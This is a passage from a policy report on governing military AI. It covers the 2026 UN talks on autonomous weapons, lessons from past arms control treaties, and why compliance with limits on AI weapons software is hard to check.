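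The group replies that the threat of force is needed to deter a government that wrongly thinks superintelligence would benefit it. It also argues that states already use force in this way, so rules on when they may do so would help prevent abuse. This is a reasonable argument for using the draft against a small country, but it is much weaker against the United States or China, because either could use its place on the council to block a finding that it had broken the rules. If one of them cheated, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting it continue, roughly as it does under MAIM.

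### What governments said in 2026

President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so he may not have been thinking of a cap on the most advanced systems, but his statement seems to rule one out. In Shenzhen in November he also said "we have to watch it". Xi Jinping's public call there to keep AI under human control fell well short of proposing a limit on training.

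Some members of Congress want to go much further. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027. Her party doesn't control the White House, so her statement is better evidence of a political debate in the United States than of a change in US policy.

Support for international rules was stronger at the United Nations. In September António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats and called for an international framework, according to kolaking's blog post opposing the idea, *The UN Wants to Govern AI. It Can Barely Govern Itself*. Other leaders there called for reining in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the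 situation required practical solutions.

More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to agree on limits for frontier AI before a summit in Geneva in June 2027, and to make companies pass safety tests before selling in their markets. The testing requirement could influence companies that need customers abroad, but a government building superintelligence for its own armed forces wouldn't need to sell it.

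## What the United Nations talks have produced

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so its talks in Geneva are the best test so far of whether the main military powers will accept binding limits on autonomous weapons. In 2026, after more than a decade of meetings, they agreed on a description of these weapons and on some general principles, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

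### From the first meetings to the 2026 deadline

The CCW's members decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, affirming that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain accountable for using them. It left each government to decide what that requires in practice.

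In December 2021 the ICRC and several campaign groups wanted the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference to start work on a treaty. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that governments agreed only to keep talking. They gave the experts ten days in 2022 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Specialists interviewed for the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* saw no mandate in that wording for serious work on a binding rule.

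The next mandate, agreed in November 2023 and running to 2026, directed the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments with opposite aims could accept the phrase. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* called it an "illusion of moving closer to negotiations". In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suspected that some governments wanted a long mandate to stop work from developing in the UN General Assembly, where they have no veto.

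During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 after a group of African states joined them, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

### How the consensus rule works

The CCW's members adopt these texts by consensus instead of voting. The chair proposes a text, and it passes if none of the 128 parties objects, so any one government can block wording it dislikes.

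In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of comments. He circulated a first version of the final report on 7 July 2026, and governments sent written objections before the last session. When delegates can't agree on a word, they put it in square brackets beside the alternatives. They have to remove every bracket before they can adopt the text, so if any remain on the last evening, they must either delete the disputed words or leave without an agreement.

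That choice is much harder for governments that want a treaty, because they lose years of work if the talks collapse. Governments content with existing law lose little, so they can hold out, and the others usually give way. In September 2026 Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on edits, which removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

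A government can also block a meeting before substantive discussion begins, because adopting the agenda and the rules of procedure takes consensus too. Russia delayed a 2022 session for two days this way. Stop Killer Robots reported that the Brazilian chair then made the session informal, which ended the recording and live streaming. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if observers faced new restrictions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).

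A government that does not block a text can still limit what it has accepted by stating its own interpretation for the record. Türkiye did this just before the experts adopted their report. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its delegate said that each "must" in the text reflects only duties a state already has, and that the references to control do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon.

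The advantage of consensus is that the main powers will have agreed to whatever emerges. It worked in 2003, when the CCW adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions that the United States, Russia, China and India have all joined. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, overlooks this protocol when it says the CCW has adopted no new weapons law in 30 years. However, the protocol mainly concerns clearing up after a war, and requires much less of armies than a limit on how they attack would.

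### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September, the last day of the experts' final session, diplomats doubted that there would be any agreement, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group adopted its report that night. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting, where other delegates listed what they had lost. The table draws on the unofficial United Nations transcript of that meeting.

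| Subject | What states agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A working description based on what a weapon can do | |
| Law | Humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons; a ban on those that target people |
| Human role | Using these weapons lawfully requires control and human judgment | A person must authorise major changes to the mission or targets |
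| Reducing risk | Measures at various stages of a weapon's life, including against bias; the weapon's expected effects must be understandable | Reliability, predictability and traceability; new legal reviews after a weapon is modified |
| Accountability | People remain responsible and cannot transfer this to a machine | Ethical considerations |

Deleting the traceability requirement could make mistakes harder to investigate. If the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles destroyed a bus, a traceable design might let investigators learn whether it misidentified the bus, searched the wrong road or received a faulty target library. The agreed text makes people accountable for the strike but doesn't require the records that would help to establish who made the mistake.

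The language on human control was also a compromise. In 2025 many governments supported "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called the term subjective, and the United States said that humanitarian law contained no such requirement. The September text refers to "control and human judgment" as a way of obeying the law, which a government can accept more easily if it believes its forces already do so. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", which could include an officer who only programs the search.

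The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the report mostly recalled general rules and did not turn them into guidance for people who build and use the weapons. That seems right, and it limits what can be concluded from the agreement. Russia and the United States accepted elements that required little of them, after helping to remove some that would have required more. The elements still give negotiators an agreed description and a treaty outline, which they had never had before. Norway called them a sufficient basis for negotiations despite "clear shortcomings".

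### The November conference

The Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed that an expert group negotiate a new protocol in 2027. The group would have met for 25 days over three sessions and delivered a draft the same year, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). On 22 October a coalition of 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing The Guardian. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to lead the talks, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

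Russia stalled the conference on the first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union. Discussions continued informally, and delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors. Antena 3 reports that on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because several non-member states could not attend the negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the final wording matches the press reports.

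| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
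| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference president said the verb was changed because some delegations objected, but did not name them in the remarks that Yeni Şafak relays from the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

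Losing the word "protocol" probably matters more than losing "negotiate", which dismayed campaigners. Governments have "elaborated" binding treaties before. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which the committee produced five years later. "Protocol" would have settled that the result was to be law. The new mandate allows the group to recommend a binding protocol but does not require it to, Anews reports. Both the group and the conference that would adopt a protocol work by consensus, so an opponent will have at least two chances to block one.

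The mandate still goes further than earlier ones. In 2021 governments told the experts to work on "possible measures", in 2023 on "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 on the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), she also regretted that the procedural disputes had kept governments from reviewing how well they were carrying out the CCW's existing rules. Those rules cover weapons that armies are using now, such as mines, so the dispute over autonomous weapons also held back work on weapons already in use.

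### Where the main powers stand

Accounts of the November talks differ on whether Russia and the United States were equally to blame. Løvold names both. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused both of blocking stronger language, though advocacy groups complained mainly about Russia. Diplomats who spoke to The Guardian said Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. These accounts can all be true if Russia did most of the blocking and the United States was content with much of the result.

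The statements each government made in September are a firmer guide to what it wants, because they are on record.

**Russia** told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said autonomous weapons had big advantages for complying with humanitarian law, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

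The United States did not rule out a binding instrument in its statement. It asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how governments apply the law. In November it proposed a five-year timetable, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can conclude a treaty in 15 months.

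**China** made the vaguest statement. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3 counts it among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But the weapons China described as unacceptable in 2022 were a narrow category. They had to be impossible to stop after launch, among other criteria, and few commanders would want such a weapon anyway.

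India wanted the group to have enough time to "continue deliberations" and to compare how governments put the agreed elements into practice. It opposed anything that would stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research, and it warned against parallel rules made elsewhere.

Israel said it was ready for more discussion and stressed that the September report did not prejudge what would follow. According to Bot Mutiny, Israel joined Russia and the United States before the November conference in resisting a timetable for a binding instrument.

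None of the five asked in September for negotiations on a treaty. China's apparent openness is encouraging but untested, since China can sound willing without having to commit to anything while Russia is certain to refuse. Russia objects to any new law, so more expert meetings are unlikely to change its position. The United States objects partly because it says some questions need more time, including how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified system needs a new review. That objection will be easier to test. If the experts settle those questions by 2028 and the United States still refuses a protocol, its request for more time will look like a way of avoiding one.

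The positions of some American allies are also unclear. The Guardian listed France and Germany in the October coalition that wanted a negotiating mandate. A month later, according to Antena 3, it listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as opponents of a binding law. France was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding rules in November, so it may have wanted negotiations without wanting every resulting rule to be binding. Türkiye's opposition is consistent with its statement in September that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

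### The votes in the General Assembly

Treaty supporters have much larger majorities at the General Assembly in New York. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has backed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | Votes in favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report from the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Consultations in New York, open to all states |
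| 2025 | 156 | That CCW members complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. In 2025 the United States joined Russia and three other countries in voting against a similar resolution. The Assembly can only recommend treaty negotiations, so a government can vote yes without taking on any duty.

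The vote totals have barely changed, but the requests have become more demanding. Far more governments supported negotiations in the 2026 UN vote than had voiced support in Geneva that March, partly because the UN has 193 members and the CCW 128, and partly because a vote in favour commits a government to little. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports the vote, which took place on 29 October, less than three weeks before the Review Conference. Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the conference.

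### Negotiating outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments serious about AI weapons must now look elsewhere. They have several ways to do so.

One option is to use Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the convention's members call a conference on a new protocol and invite every state. That takes 65 of the 128 members, and in August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that had said they were ready to negotiate. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. But some of the 66 may not be willing to overrule Russia and the United States, and with only one state to spare, the majority could disappear under pressure. Article 8 also says that such a conference adopts protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would surely argue that they still had a veto.

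The General Assembly could also vote to open negotiations, or a group of willing governments could negotiate separately, as others did for the ban on landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. In either case, supporters could put back the bans on unpredictable weapons and on targeting people.

In September, Singapore made the best argument against moving the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It said a binding agreement would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. Russia and India also oppose the move, but they have an interest in keeping the talks where they can block a treaty. South Africa fears that separate forums would deepen divisions and thinks the CCW is the most credible place to work. Its warning deserves more weight than Russia's or India's objections because South Africa wants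 negotiations.

An outside treaty would do little to restrain the American, Russian or Chinese programmes directly. Much of its value would depend on whether countries with strong but second-tier arms industries, such as France, Germany, South Korea and Türkiye, joined. If most of them refused, the treaty would mainly bind countries that buy autonomous weapons. That could still help by leaving manufacturers with fewer customers for the prohibited kinds, but the largest armies would keep buying them.

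Waiting until 2028 is also risky, because more armies may field weapons that target people in the meantime. Even if the group does finish an instrument, the September talks suggest that it will drop the most restrictive proposals to reach consensus.

Supporters of a treaty could draft one with willing governments while taking part in the Geneva talks, and offer it for signature if those talks fail. This seems better than waiting, because the threat of a treaty written without them gives opponents a reason to compromise. If Stop Killer Robots was right about 2023, fear of the General Assembly has already influenced opponents once. But the threat will work only if enough governments are willing to carry it out, and many supporters, including Brazil, still said in September that the CCW was the best place to negotiate.

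## What past arms agreements show

States have given up weapons they could do without more often than weapons they thought useful. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to restrain weapons from the medieval crossbow to modern nuclear missiles and asked why a few worked. They count an agreement as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used, whether it was an informal understanding or a ratified treaty. They found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference to its success.

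### The conditions for restraint

Whether states want to limit a weapon depends on its military value and on how horrible it seems. A weapon may seem horrible because of the wounds it causes, the civilians it kills or the instability it creates, but its military value usually matters more. For example, nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, but the nuclear powers have kept them while most states have given up gas.

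Whether a limit then works depends on four other things:

- **Clarity.** Enemies can follow a rule of "no gas" without even talking to each other. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.
- **Ability to comply.** Forces must be able to obey the rule in practice.
- **Ability to check.** Each state must be able to see whether the others are complying, whether through inspectors, satellites or its own troops at the front.
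- **Number of states.** An agreement that needs two countries is easier to reach and keep than one that needs fifty.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind, and that foreign disapproval matters much less.

### Warships and submarines

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. For every five tons allowed to Britain and to the United States, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The governments wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, and did not act because they thought battleships especially cruel. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, perhaps because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

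The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on the largest warships lasted about 14 years, although Italy understated the weight of some of its ships and navies competed to build smaller ones, which had no limits until 1930. Japan, which had always resented its smaller share, walked out of the talks on renewing the limits and let them expire at the end of 1936. A cap that gives states unequal shares lasts only while those with smaller shares accept it.

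The rules for submarines failed because crews could not obey them and survive. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and get the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost concealment, its only real protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. Britain made compliance harder by arming its merchant ships and telling them to ram or fire on submarines.

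German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. In February 1915, after Britain had declared the North Sea a military area, Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests brought back some restraint, but Germany abandoned it in January 1917 in the hope of breaking the stalemate. States reaffirmed the old rules in 1930 and 1936. In September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to follow them, but he began making exceptions within weeks. Hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

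A complete ban on submarines might have worked better, since it would have set a clear rule. Britain proposed one at the Washington conference, but France and others refused, arguing that the problem was how navies used submarines.

### Gas and germs

The first ban on gas, agreed in 1899, had a loophole because it prohibited only projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards the enemy, killing or injuring about 6,000 French soldiers. Germany answered protests by saying that the ban did not cover canisters. Britain used chlorine a few months later, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead.

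The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many states reserved the right to use it in retaliation. In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used gas in battle. Gas was still useful, since it at least forced the enemy to fight in masks, so this is strong evidence that states can hold back a useful weapon even in a desperate war. But they had learned that gas was unlikely to decide a battle, and each expected the others to retaliate. The restraint did not protect people who could not strike back. Japan used gas against Chinese troops, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust.

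Britain and Germany also tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians. Both still allowed raids on military targets in or near cities, but their crews could not aim well enough to avoid hitting civilians. On 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and both sides soon gave up restraint. An autonomous weapon that misidentified a target could have the same effect, because the enemy would see that a rule had been broken but not that a software error was the cause.

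The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession of chemical weapons and required inspections to check compliance. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. However, Syria used gas before and after it joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans possession, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention while it was building a huge secret programme, which continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

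The taboo on using germ weapons largely held, but the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, broke the ban on making them. Its leaders evidently thought the weapons worth having, and they could hide much of the work inside a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation. A government could disguise work on military AI in the same way.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. The ban has no inspectors, but Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that it had held. They credit its narrow scope, which still lets armies gain much of the same advantage from lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Unlike the UN experts' description of autonomous weapons, the ban also defines weapons by what they are designed to do, so new technology is less likely to make it obsolete.

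States first tried to regulate landmines without banning them. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons required armies to mark or record minefields and keep them away from civilians, but many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a ban at the convention's 1995 conference, so the supporters negotiated a separate treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel mines. States have since removed more than 53 million mines from their arsenals, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

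The Ottawa Treaty lost no members until December 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began to leave. Finland followed on 10 January 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026) reports that Poland plans to acquire 14.7 million mines, which would give it one of the world's largest arsenals.

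Ukraine cannot leave the mine ban treaty yet, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is at war. It says it has suspended the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for that. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports that the campaigners' annual survey, the Landmine Monitor, found Ukraine making and using new mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones. The survey counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020.

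Finland shows how a weapon's value to a state can change. It joined the mine ban treaty in 2012 and destroyed its stocks, but later reversed course. The Swedish defence research study *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), published by FOI, attributes the reversal above all to what the war in Ukraine suggested about Russian strategy and tactics. Political changes in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's population and economy. The mines were as cruel as before and the rule was as clear, but Finland's government thought it needed them more, and Russia had never promised to give them up.

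About 162 states remain in the treaty, however. Lebanon joined in 2026, in the middle of a conflict.

### Nuclear limits between the United States and Russia

The American and Soviet nuclear treaties limited the weapons both governments valued most. From 1972 they capped missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers. In 1987 the two countries banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and in 1991 they agreed to cut their long-range arsenals.

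New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year.

These limits were easier to keep because only two states had to agree, the rules applied to large objects that each side could count, and both kept enough weapons to retaliate. They also applied in peacetime, so no commander had to obey them during battle.

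Relations with third countries helped to undo arms agreements between the United States and Russia. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because of missiles in North Korea and Iran. It left the treaty banning medium-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing one, and both countries had complained that China was free to build them. Covid-19 stopped inspections under New START in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further.

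New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia proposed keeping the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia says it received no answer.

President Trump wants any new treaty to include China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to estimates in Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. China wants the two larger arsenals to shrink substantially before it accepts limits. A cap at current levels would hold China to a smaller arsenal, much as the naval ratio held Japan to a smaller fleet. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that the three presidents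 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but set no timeline.

### The same conditions applied to AI

The scores below are judgements, and "favourable" means that the condition makes restraint more likely.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems | AI in nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived horror | Mixed: high for weapons that hunt people, low for those that hit missiles or radars | Unfavourable: a person approves each target, so deaths look like ordinary errors | Favourable: a false launch could kill millions, including the launching state's own people |
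| Military value | Unfavourable: they work despite jamming and react faster than people | Unfavourable: they let an army strike far more targets | Mostly favourable: most nuclear powers gain little from automation, but a state that fears a surprise attack may want it |
| Clarity | Mixed: "never target people" is fairly clear, "control and human judgment" is not | Unfavourable: a map, a search tool and a target list shade into one another | Mixed: "a person decides to launch" is clear, but says nothing about AI in early warning |
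| Ability to comply | Mixed: planners can limit time and area, but jamming prevents supervision | Mixed: staff can check targets, but may not when rushed | Favourable: leaders control these weapons centrally |
| Ability to check | Unfavourable: the same drone can run either kind of software | Unfavourable: the software runs inside command posts | Unfavourable: launch systems are among a state's best-kept secrets |
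| Number of states | Unfavourable: many states can build them, and so can some armed groups | Unfavourable: any army can buy or adapt the software | Favourable: nine states have nuclear weapons |

Among possible limits on military AI, a ban on automated nuclear launch has the best prospects, even though outsiders can't verify compliance. Verification matters less when states have little reason to cheat, as with blinding lasers, than when they want the weapon, as the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons. But a nuclear power might come to want automated launch, and its rivals might not find out.

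Decision-support systems are the least likely to be restrained by treaty, because they are valuable and hard to define, and they don't inspire the revulsion that poison gas did. A treaty that restrained them would have few precedents.

Whether a limit on autonomous weapons would hold depends largely on what it requires. Requiring a person to approve each strike would take away a drone's main advantage when its communications are jammed, much as the duty to give a warning took away the submarine's. The ICRC's proposal partly avoids this problem by requiring supervision only where it is feasible. Its ban on targeting people is closer to the ban on gas, but violations would be harder to detect. Soldiers who saw a gas cloud knew that the enemy had broken the rule, whereas a dead soldier's comrades can't tell whether a pilot or a program selected him as a target. His death wouldn't prove a violation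 either, because a drone that legally attacks trucks will also kill their drivers.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Outsiders could check such a ban more easily. But it would also prohibit the piloted drones that Ukraine and Russia now depend on, so here too armies are least likely to accept the clearest rule.

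### Whether treaties cause restraint

States choose which treaties to join, so they may sign mainly those that ban weapons they don't want. Suppose 100 states consider banning a weapon and 80 of them have no use for it. Those 80 sign the treaty and never use the weapon. The other 20 don't sign, and half of them use it. Members and non-members then behave differently, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

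In much of the history of arms control, governments have accepted limits on weapons they had little use for. Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. Russia never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, and five members left it once they wanted mines again. Scharre and Lamberth accept that many of the successful agreements cover weapons that aren't particularly effective. The same doubt applies to promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. If governments never meant to automate that decision, the fact that they kept the promise won't show that it restrained them.

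Selection can't easily explain the nuclear treaties, though. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles that neither was likely to scrap alone. Each gave up weapons it valued because the other did the same, and the treaty made this possible by specifying what each would destroy and letting inspectors watch. Military AI is harder to trade in this way because neither side can count the other's software or see it destroyed.

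The restraint over gas in the Second World War suggests that agreements can also help by setting a clear line. Fear of retaliation was the main reason for that restraint, and Scharre and Lamberth consider the Geneva Protocol helpful but not decisive. Because of the protocol, enemies who already feared gas knew exactly where the line was. In a trust dilemma, a clear line gives each state more reason to expect that the other will hold back. This is a good argument for agreeing on simple rules even if nobody can enforce them, but only where both sides already prefer mutual restraint.

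A treaty can also affect states that later leave it. Without the mine ban treaty, Finland might still have stopped buying mines in 2012, but it would have had much less reason to destroy the ones it had. It now plans to buy a million for about €100 million and hopes to start producing them at home by 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. That would be about three years after it announced its withdrawal, a delay that shows the treaty changed what Finland did. An agreement on AI would probably have a weaker lasting effect, because an army that had only disabled its drones' autonomous mode could restore it with a software update.

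## Whether compliance could be checked

A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that such checks rely on physical measurements that experts can confirm independently, and argue that nobody has anything comparable for AI.

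### Why software is harder to check than missiles

An inspector examining the drone that hunts air-defence vehicles couldn't tell from its hardware whether it needs a person's approval for each attack. She would have to read the code, which few armies would allow. Even if she found no autonomous mode, the army could install a different version after she left. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack autonomously.

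Scharre and Lamberth likewise point out that an army can update the software on many weapons far more easily than it can build more missiles. They think inspections will remain a weak check unless engineers learn to monitor software continuously or build the limits into the hardware.

Rules about visible features avoid this problem. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever warheads they carried, because a rule against nuclear warheads alone would have been harder to check. Similarly, Altmann thinks a ban on all armed drones would be best because inspectors can see bomb bays and weapon mountings. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he didn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

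Compliance is even harder to check for decision-support systems such as Maven. The most important factor is whether officers examine each target before they approve it. An inspector could not learn this from Maven's code, because it depends on the staff and how much time they have.

### What an inspection gives away

A state can try to prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but states seldom do this. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because any deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating likely to fail, but they must not learn so much that the other side would do better to attack or arm than to keep the deal. If no level of access meets both requirements, and spying alone isn't enough, the two sides won't reach a deal.

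Weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s show how badly checking compliance can go. Inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. The same office handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had also placed its own people in inspection teams. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at the most sensitive sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had something to hide.

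The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them at its own plants. The United States and the Soviet Union settled for much narrower access. At one factory, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

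Inspectors would find it difficult to confirm that an AI targeting system proposes only military objects as targets and that a person approves each strike.

| What inspectors might ask for | What it would show about compliance | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The program's code | Whether it can attack without approval, in that version | How the system works and where it is weak |
| The library of target signatures | Which kinds of object it looks for | Which of the rival's vehicles it can recognise |
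| Test results | How often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones | The conditions in which it fails |
| Records of past strikes | Whether people approved them, and how fast | Sources of intelligence and habits of command |

If a rival learned which of its launchers an army's image-recognition system tends to miss, it could protect them better in a war. The army would therefore want to show inspectors as little as possible, perhaps only a supervised demonstration on images it had chosen. Such a demonstration would prove little about the version the army uses in combat.

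Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* why states accepted inspectors at nuclear plants, even though the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. Nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its reactors, but it raised no concern about wider military secrets.

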